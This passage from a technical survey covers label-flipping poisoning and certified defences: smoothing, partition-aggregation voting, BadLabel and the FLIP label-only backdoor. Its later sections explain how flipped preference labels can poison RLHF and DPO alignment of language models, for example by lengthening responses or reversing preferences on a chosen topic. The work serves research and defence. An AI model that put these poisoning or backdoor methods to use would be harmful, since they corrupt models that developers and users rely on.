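where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation and the classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Flipping label $i$ therefore adds or subtracts $\alpha_i$, and nobody needs to retrain anything.

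Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent terms. The Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of one half, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on $p$. This requires no sampling of random labels, so the certificate has no failure probability.

Large radii could not be certified without this calculation. For the closed form to certify 100 flips at $q=0.3$, the losing class must have a vote share below about $10^{-30}$, and no feasible number of trained models could establish that. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library for some datasets.

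The shortcut works because the score is linear in the labels. A deep network's output is not linear in them, because each label affects later gradient steps. The derivation of the closed form covers deep networks, but the efficient method covers only linear classifiers on fixed features. The features must also come from a source the attacker can't alter, because if the poisoned labels had shaped them, a flip would change $\alpha$ as well.

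Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained features differently for each dataset. For the digits 1 and 7, they trained a network on the other eight digits and used its features. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they used SimCLR to learn features from the images alone. For the IMDB film reviews, they averaged word vectors that Google had trained on news text.

### Certified accuracy under smoothing

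The digits 1 and 7 give 13,007 training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked an undefended network, retraining only its last layer. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Flips | Undefended, measured under attack | Smoothed, certified, $q=0.3$ | Smoothed, certified, $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| 500 | 46.7 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
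| 2,000 | 0.7 | 40.9 | 50.7 |

At 100 flips the undefended network seems to do slightly better, but its figures come from attacks that Rosenfeld and colleagues call rudimentary, and a better attack could lower them. The certified figures hold against every possible attack. By 500 flips the comparison clearly favours smoothing, since even the rudimentary attacks push the undefended figures far below the certified ones.

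All the figures in the table are for an attacker who can choose a new set of flips for each test image. The 15.0% therefore means that for 85% of test images, the attacks found some set of at most 1,000 flips that leaves the image misclassified, but not necessarily the same set for each image. Defending against this attacker makes sense when each decision matters to somebody, as in the loan and parole decisions that Rosenfeld and colleagues mention. For a spam filter under a single indiscriminate attack, certified accuracy probably understates how well the classifier would do.

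A classifier that always gives the same answer is right about half the time on two balanced classes, however many labels an attacker flips. At $q=0.3$, the certified accuracy drops below this level somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 flips. The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, from 99.1% to about 94.5%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how loose their certificates are by attacking their own smoothed classifier, flipping the labels with the most influential weights $\alpha_i$. On the digits, accuracy under attack stayed within 10 percentage points of the certified accuracy. Much larger certified radii would therefore require a different classifier rather than a better proof for the same one.

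On CIFAR-10, with $q=0.012$, certified accuracy was 62.3% at 100 flips, 50% at 175 (0.35% of the labels) and 44.9% at 200. On Dogfish, with only 1,800 training images, 23 flips were enough to change the undefended model's prediction on more than 99% of test images, whereas the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3%.

IMDB was harder. The classifier got about 79% of reviews right without an attack, but the best certified accuracy was 53.9% at 100 flips out of 25,000, and it was below 50% at every noise level at 200 flips. With $q=0.01$, certified accuracy was 62.8% at a single flip, so for about a sixth of reviews the classifier was right but couldn't certify even one flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the features, because most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film. They write that less noise gave higher certified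 accuracy on this dataset, but their figures show this only from 100 flips upwards. At 50 flips or fewer, $q=0.1$ gave the highest certified accuracy.

### Voting over parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took a simpler approach. Instead of adding noise to every label, they divide the data so that each label can reach only one voter. Their version for label flips is called SS-DPA, for semi-supervised deep partition aggregation:

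1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them out in that order into $k$ parts, as one deals cards to $k$ players.
3. Learn features from all the images, again without labels.
4. Train one classifier on each part, using the shared features and only that part's labels.
5. Predict the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower index wins.

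Sorting ignores the labels, so a flip never moves an image to another part. It can affect one classifier, and the worst that classifier can do is switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. That narrows the gap by two votes. If class $c$ leads with $n_c$ votes, the certified radius is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{I}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the indicator accounts for ties.

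Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote, 620 for the leading class and 280 for a runner-up with a lower index. The formula gives $(620-281)/2=169.5$, so 169 flips are safe. If 169 votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, the leading class still wins 451 to 449. One more switch ties them at 450, and the runner-up wins the tie because its index is lower.

The proof's only assumption about the classifiers is that their training is deterministic. Levine and Feizi ensure this by fixing the order of the examples and the random seed for each part. They also assume that no image appears twice in the training set. Unlike Rosenfeld's shortcut, the proof applies to deep networks, and it doesn't require convexity or any assumption about the data distribution.

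Earlier ensemble methods trained each classifier on a random subset of the data. Dividing the data into fixed, disjoint parts instead leaves the ensemble only slightly more exposed to flipped labels. With 60,000 labels, 50 labels per classifier and 200 flips, a random subset has a 15.4% chance of containing at least one flipped label, while with fixed parts the flips can affect at most 16.7% of the classifiers. In return, the defender can count the votes exactly, with no sampling error.

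Levine and Feizi tested SS-DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column shows the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%:

| Dataset | Training labels | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 80.8 | 95.6 | 485 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 57.7 | 93.9 | 645 |
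| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 400 | 83.6 | 95.8 | 176 |

No prediction can have a radius above $k/2$, because that many switched votes overturn even a unanimous result. On CIFAR-10 with 50 or 250 parts, the figure in the last column is at or almost at this limit, and only more parts can raise it. But with more parts, each classifier gets fewer labels. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST classifier has 20 labels and is right only 57.7% of the time. The vote is still right 93.9% of the time, because the classifiers' errors are spread over different digits.

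SS-DPA certifies more than twice as many flips on CIFAR-10 as smoothing, 392 against 175. Some of that difference probably comes from the classifiers rather than the certificates. Both methods used SimCLR features, but the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was below 72% at a single flip, while SS-DPA's vote of 1,000 classifiers was 89% accurate on clean data. The MNIST comparison is even less informative about the certificates, because Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 simple statistical features there and their classifier was less than 60% accurate before any attack.

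The features also let classifiers work with so few labels. Levine and Feizi's more general version, DPA, defends against attackers who can insert or remove whole examples. Such an attacker could corrupt shared features, so each network learns only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts of CIFAR-10, the vote of these networks was right only 44.5% of the time, half the accuracy of SS-DPA. With 50 parts, it was right 70.2% of the time and certified half the test images against 9 inserted or removed examples.

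Although the theorem covers deep networks trained from scratch on labels, the classifiers that vote in SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are linear models on fixed SimCLR features. Rosenfeld's results also come from linear models on fixed features.

### One label per voter

For the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi used the finest possible partition, giving each of the 13,007 voters one label. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. A voter whose image is labelled 7 predicts 7 for every image in that image's cluster and 1 for every image in the other. The labels are used only to decide, by majority vote, which cluster is which digit.

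This classifier classifies 95.5% of test images correctly, and an attacker needs more than 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels, to change any of its predictions. The $2\eta$ error floor from learning theory would be above 90% at this noise rate, but it applies to the worst possible distribution, and these two digits form separate clusters. Even with no attacker, the method would fail on classes that don't separate without labels.

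The example shows how much of SS-DPA's strength can come from unlabelled data. Trusting the inputs is reasonable when the attacker can only flip labels, but the certificate no longer applies if the attacker can also insert images.

### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

Two later methods get larger radii from the same kind of vote. Finite Aggregation, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, lets the parts overlap. It divides the data into $kd$ pieces and gives each piece to $d$ of $kd$ classifiers, so every classifier still sees about $1/k$ of the data. With $d=1$ this is ordinary DPA.

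One poisoned example now reaches $d$ classifiers, but there are also $d$ times as many votes, and the defender can check how those classifiers vote. Suppose $d=3$, and the three classifiers that use a certain piece vote for the leader, the runner-up and some other class. Poisoning that piece can shrink the gap between the leader and the runner-up by two votes through the first classifier, none through the second and one through the third. The total is three votes, whereas the bound used in the DPA certificate would be six. To get the certified radius, Wang and colleagues add up the largest possible reductions, one per piece, until the total reaches the gap.

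On CIFAR-10 with $k=50$ and $d=32$, this raised certified accuracy at 10 inserted or removed examples from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gain on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Training takes $d$ times as long, so these gains required 32 times the computation.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changed the voting rule instead. A plain vote ignores how classifiers that voted for other classes score the top two. The paper's method adds a second round, in which every classifier votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 classifiers voted for neither of the top two. If 70 of those score the leader higher, the second round goes 690 to 310, and overturning it takes 190 flips instead of 170.

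The attacker also gets new options. It may take less poisoning to push the leader out in the first round, or to bring a third class into the run-off that would beat the leader. The certificate has to cover every route, so Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower limit on the poisoning each one requires and take the smallest.

The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points over DPA and about the same over Finite Aggregation. It needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d=16$. Once the attack budget reached 15 examples, the run-off with 50 parts certified more images than Finite Aggregation with $d=32$. Accuracy without an attack falls slightly, because classifiers that are wrong about an image now take part in the final decision.

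Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but very little of it comes from the run-off. They trained 32 networks on every part and averaged their scores before the vote, and the run-off added at most 3.7 points to this boosted version on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 changed examples rose from 27.5% with 16 networks per part to 47.6% with 32, but the same doubling added only 0.4 points on GTSRB. Something besides the number of networks may have differed between the two CIFAR-10 runs, so the 27-point gain may not be typical.

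Neither group measured label flips. Their attackers insert and remove examples, so a flip counts as one removal plus one insertion. In the experiments, both methods assign images to pieces by pixel values, so a flipped example stays in its piece and the counting arguments should carry over to flips. It is unknown how large the gains would be with SS-DPA's much more accurate classifiers.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much certified accuracy understates the guaranteed accuracy under a single attack. With one inserted or removed example and 50 parts of CIFAR-10, DPA certified 67.9% of test images individually, while the guaranteed accuracy was 68.8%. The calculation becomes very expensive for larger attacks, where the difference is probably bigger. (They call the individual measure "certified fraction" and reserve "certified accuracy" for the other one.)

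### The price of a certificate

Each classifier in SS-DPA is small. The 1,000 classifiers for CIFAR-10 take a third of a minute each to train, or about five and a half hours in total on one graphics card, plus the time to learn the features once. The 3,000 classifiers for MNIST take about eight hours. Different cards can train them in parallel. Training would take far longer if every classifier were a large network that had to learn its own features.

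Splitting the training data into more parts reduces accuracy more where good label-free features don't exist. With SimCLR features, SS-DPA lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of parts, $k$, rose from 50 to 1,000. DPA, which can't share features, lost more than 25. The defender also has to choose $k$ before knowing how strong the attack will be, and a $k$ large enough for a strong attack reduces accuracy even if no attack comes.

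The certified budgets are small compared with those of the attacks on SVMs, which flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. Apart from the two-cluster example, the largest certified budget in this section's experiments with SS-DPA is 645 flips on MNIST, about 1.1% of the labels. The certificate doesn't rule out a successful attack with a 10% budget, though such an attack could still fail.

Part of this gap comes from the voting certificate's pessimistic assumption that a single flip can make any classifier vote for whichever class the attacker chooses. This is true when each classifier has one label, but less plausible when it is trained on 50 or 1,000, since changing its vote may take several well-chosen flips. If every vote took two flips to change, the 620-to-280 result would withstand 339 flips instead of 169. The assumption also favours splitting the data into many small parts, because the certificate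 is no stronger when individual classifiers are hard to poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* drops the assumption and, on CIFAR-10, certifies more flips with 10 parts than the voting certificate does with 1,000.

Both methods also require one party to hold all the data. Smoothing needs the features and labels of every training example to compute $\alpha$, and SS-DPA needs all the images to sort them and learn shared features. Levine and Feizi point out that federated averaging also trains models on separate parts of a dataset, but the averaging lets a false label held by one client influence every model from the next round on. The certificate requires the models to stay separate until they vote, which a server could arrange by training one model for each group of clients.

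## Deep networks trained on one pooled dataset

Most of the certified results so far come from linear models on fixed features. A deep network usually learns its features from the labels, so a false label can affect every layer.

### Memorising random labels and tolerating them

Two papers seemed to disagree about how much wrong labels matter. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class. Standard image networks still fitted the training labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on test images. Their ability to memorise arbitrary labels suggested that they would be easy to mislead. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, yet their networks still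 classified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

Both results can hold because the labels carried no information in the first experiment but some in the second. In the second, a random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels (one honest and 100 random), about 11 are right and about 10 name each wrong digit. The right digit is therefore slightly more common than any other, which a network can detect if it has enough examples. Rolnick and colleagues also left all the honest labels in place, whereas an attacker who flips labels removes honest ones.

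It also matters when training stops. Later studies found that networks tend to fit honest labels before false ones, a pattern called early learning. The baseline experiments in *BadLabel* show it clearly. They used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with random flips, and recorded the best test accuracy at any epoch and the average over the last ten epochs (in per cent):

| Labels flipped | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
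|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| 40 | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| 60 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| 80 | 43.0 | 17.2 |

The network's final accuracy is always close to the share of correct labels in the training data. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training image would score about the same, which suggests that by the end of training the network has memorised the false labels and repeats them on similar test images. Accuracy peaks much higher earlier in training, but the defender needs some trustworthy labels to know when to stop training.

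Newer training methods use early learning systematically. DivideMix, for example, measures the loss on each training image after a few epochs, keeps the labels with low losses and treats the other images as unlabelled. Its final accuracy was 94.6% with 60% random flips. Another method, SOP, reached 89.8% with 80% random flips. Heavy random noise is therefore much less of a problem for deep networks than it seemed in 2017, at least on this dataset.

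### Why the SVM attacks don't carry over

Attacks such as alfa rely on SVM training having a solution that the attacker can compute exactly, whereas a deep network has no unique optimum to differentiate through. The attacker could differentiate through the whole training run instead, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, call that computationally intractable. (Infinitely wide networks are an exception, because they train like kernel methods, and exact certificates exist for them.)

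Trial and error also takes too much computation. The correlated-clusters attack needs roughly 10,000 training runs for 100 flips. For a network that takes an hour to train, that is more than a year of computation.

Having more classes makes the search even larger. There are more than $10^{3000}$ ways to flip 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. Attacks on deep networks therefore replace the two-level problem with something much easier to compute.

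### BadLabel

BadLabel needs only one training run. The attacker trains a network on the honest labels and keeps a table of scores $z$, with a row for each image and a column for each class. The table starts as the honest labels, written as ones and zeros. After every epoch the attacker updates it with a small step size $\delta$ and rescales it:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\delta\,\nabla_Y\,\ell(Y,f_t(X)).$$

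For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the label entry for class $j$ is $-\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the network's probability for that class, so each update adds $\delta\log p_j$ to that class's score. Suppose the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 90% for cat, 9.9% for dog and 0.1% for truck. The logarithms are $-0.1$, $-2.3$ and $-6.9$, so the score for truck falls fastest. After 120 epochs, the attacker relabels the images with the lowest scores in the table, giving each one its lowest-scoring class.

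This attack amounts to furthest-first flipping for many classes. It picks images that the attacker's network classifies confidently and gives them the least plausible labels. Like alfa's first round, it ignores how the flips will affect training, because the attacker's network is never trained on them.

The false labels tend to form clusters far from the class boundaries, and a new network can learn a cluster of mislabelled images as easily as a real class. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, the false labels had lower losses than the unflipped ones after five epochs, and the two groups later became almost impossible to tell apart by their loss. The attack doesn't optimise for this directly. A network trained only on unflipped labels would fit the chosen flips worse than any other labels in the dataset, so they become hard to detect only when a network trains on them.

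With ordinary training, BadLabel lowered the final accuracy at 40% flips to 55.7%, compared with 64.8% for random flips. The peak fell much further, from 79.9% to 58.8%. Most of the extra damage therefore comes from removing the benefit of early learning, so methods that depend on early learning suffer most. The experiments in *BadLabel* tested eleven of them. For some of these, and for the paper's own defence, the final accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

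| Training method | 20% random | 20% BadLabel | 40% random | 40% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6 | 75.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| DivideMix | 96.0 | 82.1 | 94.7 | 57.7 |
| SOP | 96.1 | 82.6 | 95.5 | 61.9 |
| ProMix | 97.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 44.1 |
| RoG | 87.5 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.3 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 86.0 |

At 20% flips, ProMix and RoG lost less than 3 percentage points, so the paper's claim of large drops for all eleven methods is too strong at that rate. On CIFAR-100, RoG did better with 20% BadLabel flips than with 20% random ones (70.6% against 66.7%). RoG fits a separate classifier to the network's hidden features, so BadLabel may damage these features less than the network's own predictions.

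Robust DivideMix, the defence proposed in the same paper, changes how DivideMix separates the labels. Before computing the losses, it moves every label a small step in the direction that increases its loss. False labels were more sensitive to this step, and their losses rose above those of the correct labels. The defence then works much as DivideMix does.

At 40% and 60% flips on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix was far ahead of the other methods, with 73.3% final accuracy at 60%. ProMix was better at 20% on CIFAR-10, and RoG was better at 20% and 40% on CIFAR-100, although the paper claims that Robust DivideMix led everywhere. At 80% *random* flips on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix reached only 61.0%, compared with 81.6% for the original DivideMix. The flips were designed against ordinary training, so an attacker who knew about the extra step might choose different ones.

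Even the smallest of these budgets, 20%, is 10,000 labels on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants to cause specific errors can succeed with far fewer flips.

### Backdoors from labels alone

Ordinary backdoor attacks alter training images as well as labels, but Jha, Hayase and Oh showed that changing labels can be enough. Their attack, FLIP, leaves every training image clean, and the attacker first uses the trigger on the trained model. They consider crowdsourced annotation, where strangers supply the labels but the defender controls the images.

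To turn trucks that carry a trigger into deer, for instance, FLIP goes through three stages:

1. The attacker privately trains an "expert" network with an ordinary backdoor, using truck images that carry the trigger and the label "deer", and saves its parameters along the way.
2. The attacker looks for labels on the clean images that would push a network in the same direction. Starting from saved parameters $\theta$, one training step on the backdoored batch leads to $u$. A step on the clean versions of the same images, with adjustable labels, leads to $v$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce $\|u-v\|^2/\|u-\theta\|^2$, which compares the gap between the two results with the length of the expert's own step.
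3. The adjusted labels are "soft", meaning that they spread weight over several classes. The attacker ranks the images by how far the best wrong class is ahead of the right one and flips the top $m$ labels to that wrong class.

The second stage avoids the intractable part of the two-level problem because the attacker only has to differentiate through a single training step. If the victim's steps matched the expert's exactly throughout training, the victim would end up with the expert's backdoor. In practice they match only roughly, and rounding soft labels to single classes adds more error.

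Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a network called ResNet-32. One adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image, one puts small black-and-white patches in the corners, and one alters three pixels. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trucks that the model assigns to the target class (in per cent):

| Flips | Wave | Corner patches | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
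| 150 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 |

With corner patches, 300 flips (0.6% of the labels) were nearly always enough, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only half a percentage point. The wave pattern needed 1,000 flips for a similar success rate and lowered that accuracy by 1.7 points. The three-pixel trigger never worked well. Relabelling trucks as the target class, whether random trucks or those that most resemble the trigger, took about ten times as many flips as FLIP.

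On other networks, the success rate with the wave pattern and 1,000 flips was 81.2% for ResNet-18 and 48.0% for VGG-19. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the success rate levelled off at about 57%.

The attacker doesn't have to know the victim's network architecture. With 1,500 label flips designed for a ResNet-32, the attack had a 98% success rate on a ResNet-18. Flips designed for the ResNet-18 itself reached only 82.4%, so FLIP probably doesn't find the best available flips. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model, 1,500 flips succeeded 40% of the time. Knowing only part of the training data weakened the attack more than not knowing the architecture.

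The certificates from the previous section hold for any fixed test input, including triggered images. SS-DPA's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 50% at 392 flips, more flips than the corner-patch backdoor needs. But that accuracy was measured on ordinary test images, and a triggered truck could easily have a smaller certified radius.

Jha and colleagues also considered distillation, in which a "student" network trains on clean images with labels from a "teacher" network. Distillation had seemed safe from backdoors. When the teacher had an ordinary backdoor with a 99.9% success rate, the backdoor worked on the student for only 0.2% of triggered images. A version of FLIP that keeps the soft labels plants a backdoor in the student, but it changes labels more subtly than a flip can.

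### FLORAL

Adversarial training usually means training a network on inputs that an attacker has altered. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies the idea to labels. Its method, FLORAL, trains an SVM while a simulated attacker keeps flipping the labels that currently influence it most.

They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The SVM leads by choosing its dual weights $\alpha$. The attacker responds with a set $S$ of $k$ flips that maximises $\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i$, and the SVM has to minimise its usual dual objective with the resulting labels $\tilde y$. The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped examples and not the SVM's loss. In each round:

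1. The attacker finds the $B$ examples with the largest weights and flips $k$ of them at random.
2. The SVM takes one gradient step on its objective with the new labels.
3. The SVM adjusts the result to satisfy the constraints of the dual problem, one of which changes with the labels.

The flips start from the original training labels each time, so they don't accumulate. Bal and colleagues prove that training converges to an equilibrium of the game if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and the step size is small enough. The proof doesn't establish an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do.

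The simulated attacker is unusual because it flips examples with large weights, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, whereas alfa starts with confidently classified examples, whose weight is zero. Bal and colleagues argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot, but furthest-first flips did rather well against linear SVMs in the 2015 experiments.

FLORAL may also work because its simulated attacker corrects labels that were already false. If the SVM fits a falsely labeled training example badly, that example has the maximum weight $C$, and the simulated attacker is likely to flip its label back. Bal and colleagues do find that FLORAL corrects 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels during training.

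To protect a neural network, the defender removes its output layer and trains FLORAL on the features from the last remaining layer. Bal and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the IMDB film reviews. They chose the flips by finding the reviews that most influenced RoBERTa. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Flips | RoBERTa | Plain SVM on its features | Nearest-neighbour relabelling, then SVM | FLORAL |
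|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.3 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 86.1 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| 40% | 77.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL is 9.2 percentage points better than RoBERTa, and a plain SVM on the same features is 8.7 points better, so adversarial training adds only 0.5 points on this dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the SVMs because the attacker chose the flips to hurt RoBERTa. The SVMs would also have an advantage if RoBERTa learned its features from unflipped labels.

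The game makes a bigger difference on Moon, a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. In one setting with 20% of labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.5% accuracy and a plain SVM reached 77.1%. A neural network adversarially trained against altered *inputs* came close to FLORAL, at 85.3%.

FLORAL handles more than two classes by training one SVM per class to separate it from the others, each with its own simulated attacker. Bal and colleagues also report good results against alfa and two other published attacks, but none of these was designed to defeat FLORAL. They acknowledge that it may do worse in other attack scenarios. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* groups it with heuristic defences, many of which have failed once attackers adapted to them. The paper doesn't test FLORAL, however.

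### Flipped preferences in language models

Developers often tune language models on human preferences. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $z$, and marks the better one. The label is $w=+1$ if that is $y$ and $w=-1$ if it is $z$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model $r$ first learns to predict these choices by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(w\,[r(x,y)-r(x,z)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

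and the language model then learns to write responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly.

Flipping a preference label swaps the winner and the loser in a pair of responses. Unlike a flipped class label, which misdescribes a single example (a photograph of a cat labeled as a truck), a flipped preference only reverses a ranking, and both responses may be good or both bad. The trained model also never outputs a preference label. The damage appears in the text it writes, so test error isn't the natural measure.

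It is also harder to tell which preference labels are correct. *RLTHF: Targeted Human Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper on cheaper annotation, flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, because a model disagreed with them. DPO then gave better results than with the original labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat labeling errors as noise whose probability depends on the pair, much as in Massart noise.

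*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips an attacker needs. Their attacker is an annotator who can set the labels but can't change the prompts or responses. Suppose the reward is linear in fixed features, and let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$. If $\theta_i$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first one, the trained reward satisfies

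$$\sum_i\sigma(r^\top\phi_i)\,\phi_i=\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i.$$

The labels affect the reward only through the sum on the right, so two sets of flips that change this sum equally have the same effect. With a single feature and three pairs whose differences are 1, 1 and 2, flipping the third label has the same effect as flipping the first two. To look for the smallest equivalent set, the attacker lets labels take fractional values, solves a linear programme and rounds the answer. This reduces the number of flips more when a dataset has many more pairs than features.

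Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack, RLHFPoison, which flipped 5% of the labels to make the model write longer responses. They then used their method to reduce the number of flips. They trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) and on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs), and compared response lengths with those of models trained on the original labels:

| Dataset | Model | Increase in length, 5% flips | Reduction in flips | Increase after the reduction |
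|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |

Flipping 5% of the preferences more than doubled the length of responses from both Llama models on HH-RLHF. On that dataset, the method reduced the number of flips but also weakened the effect, by half for Phi-3.5-mini, so these figures don't show whether it does better than running RLHFPoison with fewer flips. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of flips, which is what the theory suggests.

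The theory also assumes fixed features, but DPO trained the whole model. When features can change, there may be more than one best reward function, and the attack's success can depend on the starting point and the training algorithm. Kusaka and colleagues therefore computed the flips from the model's initial features, treating them as fixed.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses DPO for log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Flipping pair $i$ then changes the gradient of the training loss by

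$$w_i\,\beta\,\phi_i,$$

where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. The change doesn't depend on the current parameters, because the probabilities of the two possible labels always add up to 1. An attacker with a target policy in mind can therefore compute the gradient $g$ of the honest loss at that policy and look for flips whose changes add up to $-g$.

Each feature vector has length at most 1, so one flip can change the gradient by at most $2\beta$. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips, or 100 when $\beta=0.1$ and $\|g\|=20$. The paper also gives conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach the target. Each condition applies to a single target policy, so the attacker might still reach another harmful one. The experiments are small and start from planted attacks. In one, two search methods recovered 7 planted flips among 50 real comparisons.

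For other kinds of policy, including language models in which all parameters are trained, the change generally depends on the parameter values, so the attacker can't compute it once in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fixed change for defence. Its two versions of DPO discard or reweight comparisons, and it proves a limit on how far any $K$ flips can push the gradient from its value on clean data. This limit on the gradient doesn't certify any particular response.

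## Wide networks treated as support vector machines

Exact results on label flips require a training problem with a single optimum and a kernel that false labels can't change. Ordinary deep networks have neither, but very wide ones come close to having both, and in the limit of infinite width, training one can reduce to training an SVM.

### The neural tangent kernel

Adjusting a network to fit one training example also changes its output on other inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the score of a two-class network with parameters $\theta$, and let gradient descent take very small steps. The score of any input $x$ then changes at the rate

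$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i\ell'(f(x_i),y_i)\,\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. If a step raises the score of $x_i$, then $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how much it raises the score of $x$.

In a network of finite width, $\Theta$ changes during training because the gradients depend on the parameters. The change is smaller in wider networks because each parameter has to move less to fit the same data. In the infinite-width limit, $\Theta$ keeps its initial value throughout training, and that value does not depend on the random initialization. This fixed function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

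Some networks have an NTK with a simple formula. Take one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and scale all inputs to the same suitable length. The kernel then depends only on $u$, the cosine of the angle between two inputs:

$$\Theta=\frac{u\,(\pi-\arccos u)}{\pi}+\frac{\sqrt{1-u^2}}{2\pi}.$$

It is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs.

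A fixed kernel also means that the network doesn't learn features from its labels and instead behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. False labels can change how the model weighs these features but not the features themselves. This makes the theory tractable, but in ordinary deep learning false labels can change the features too.

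### From the hinge loss to an SVM

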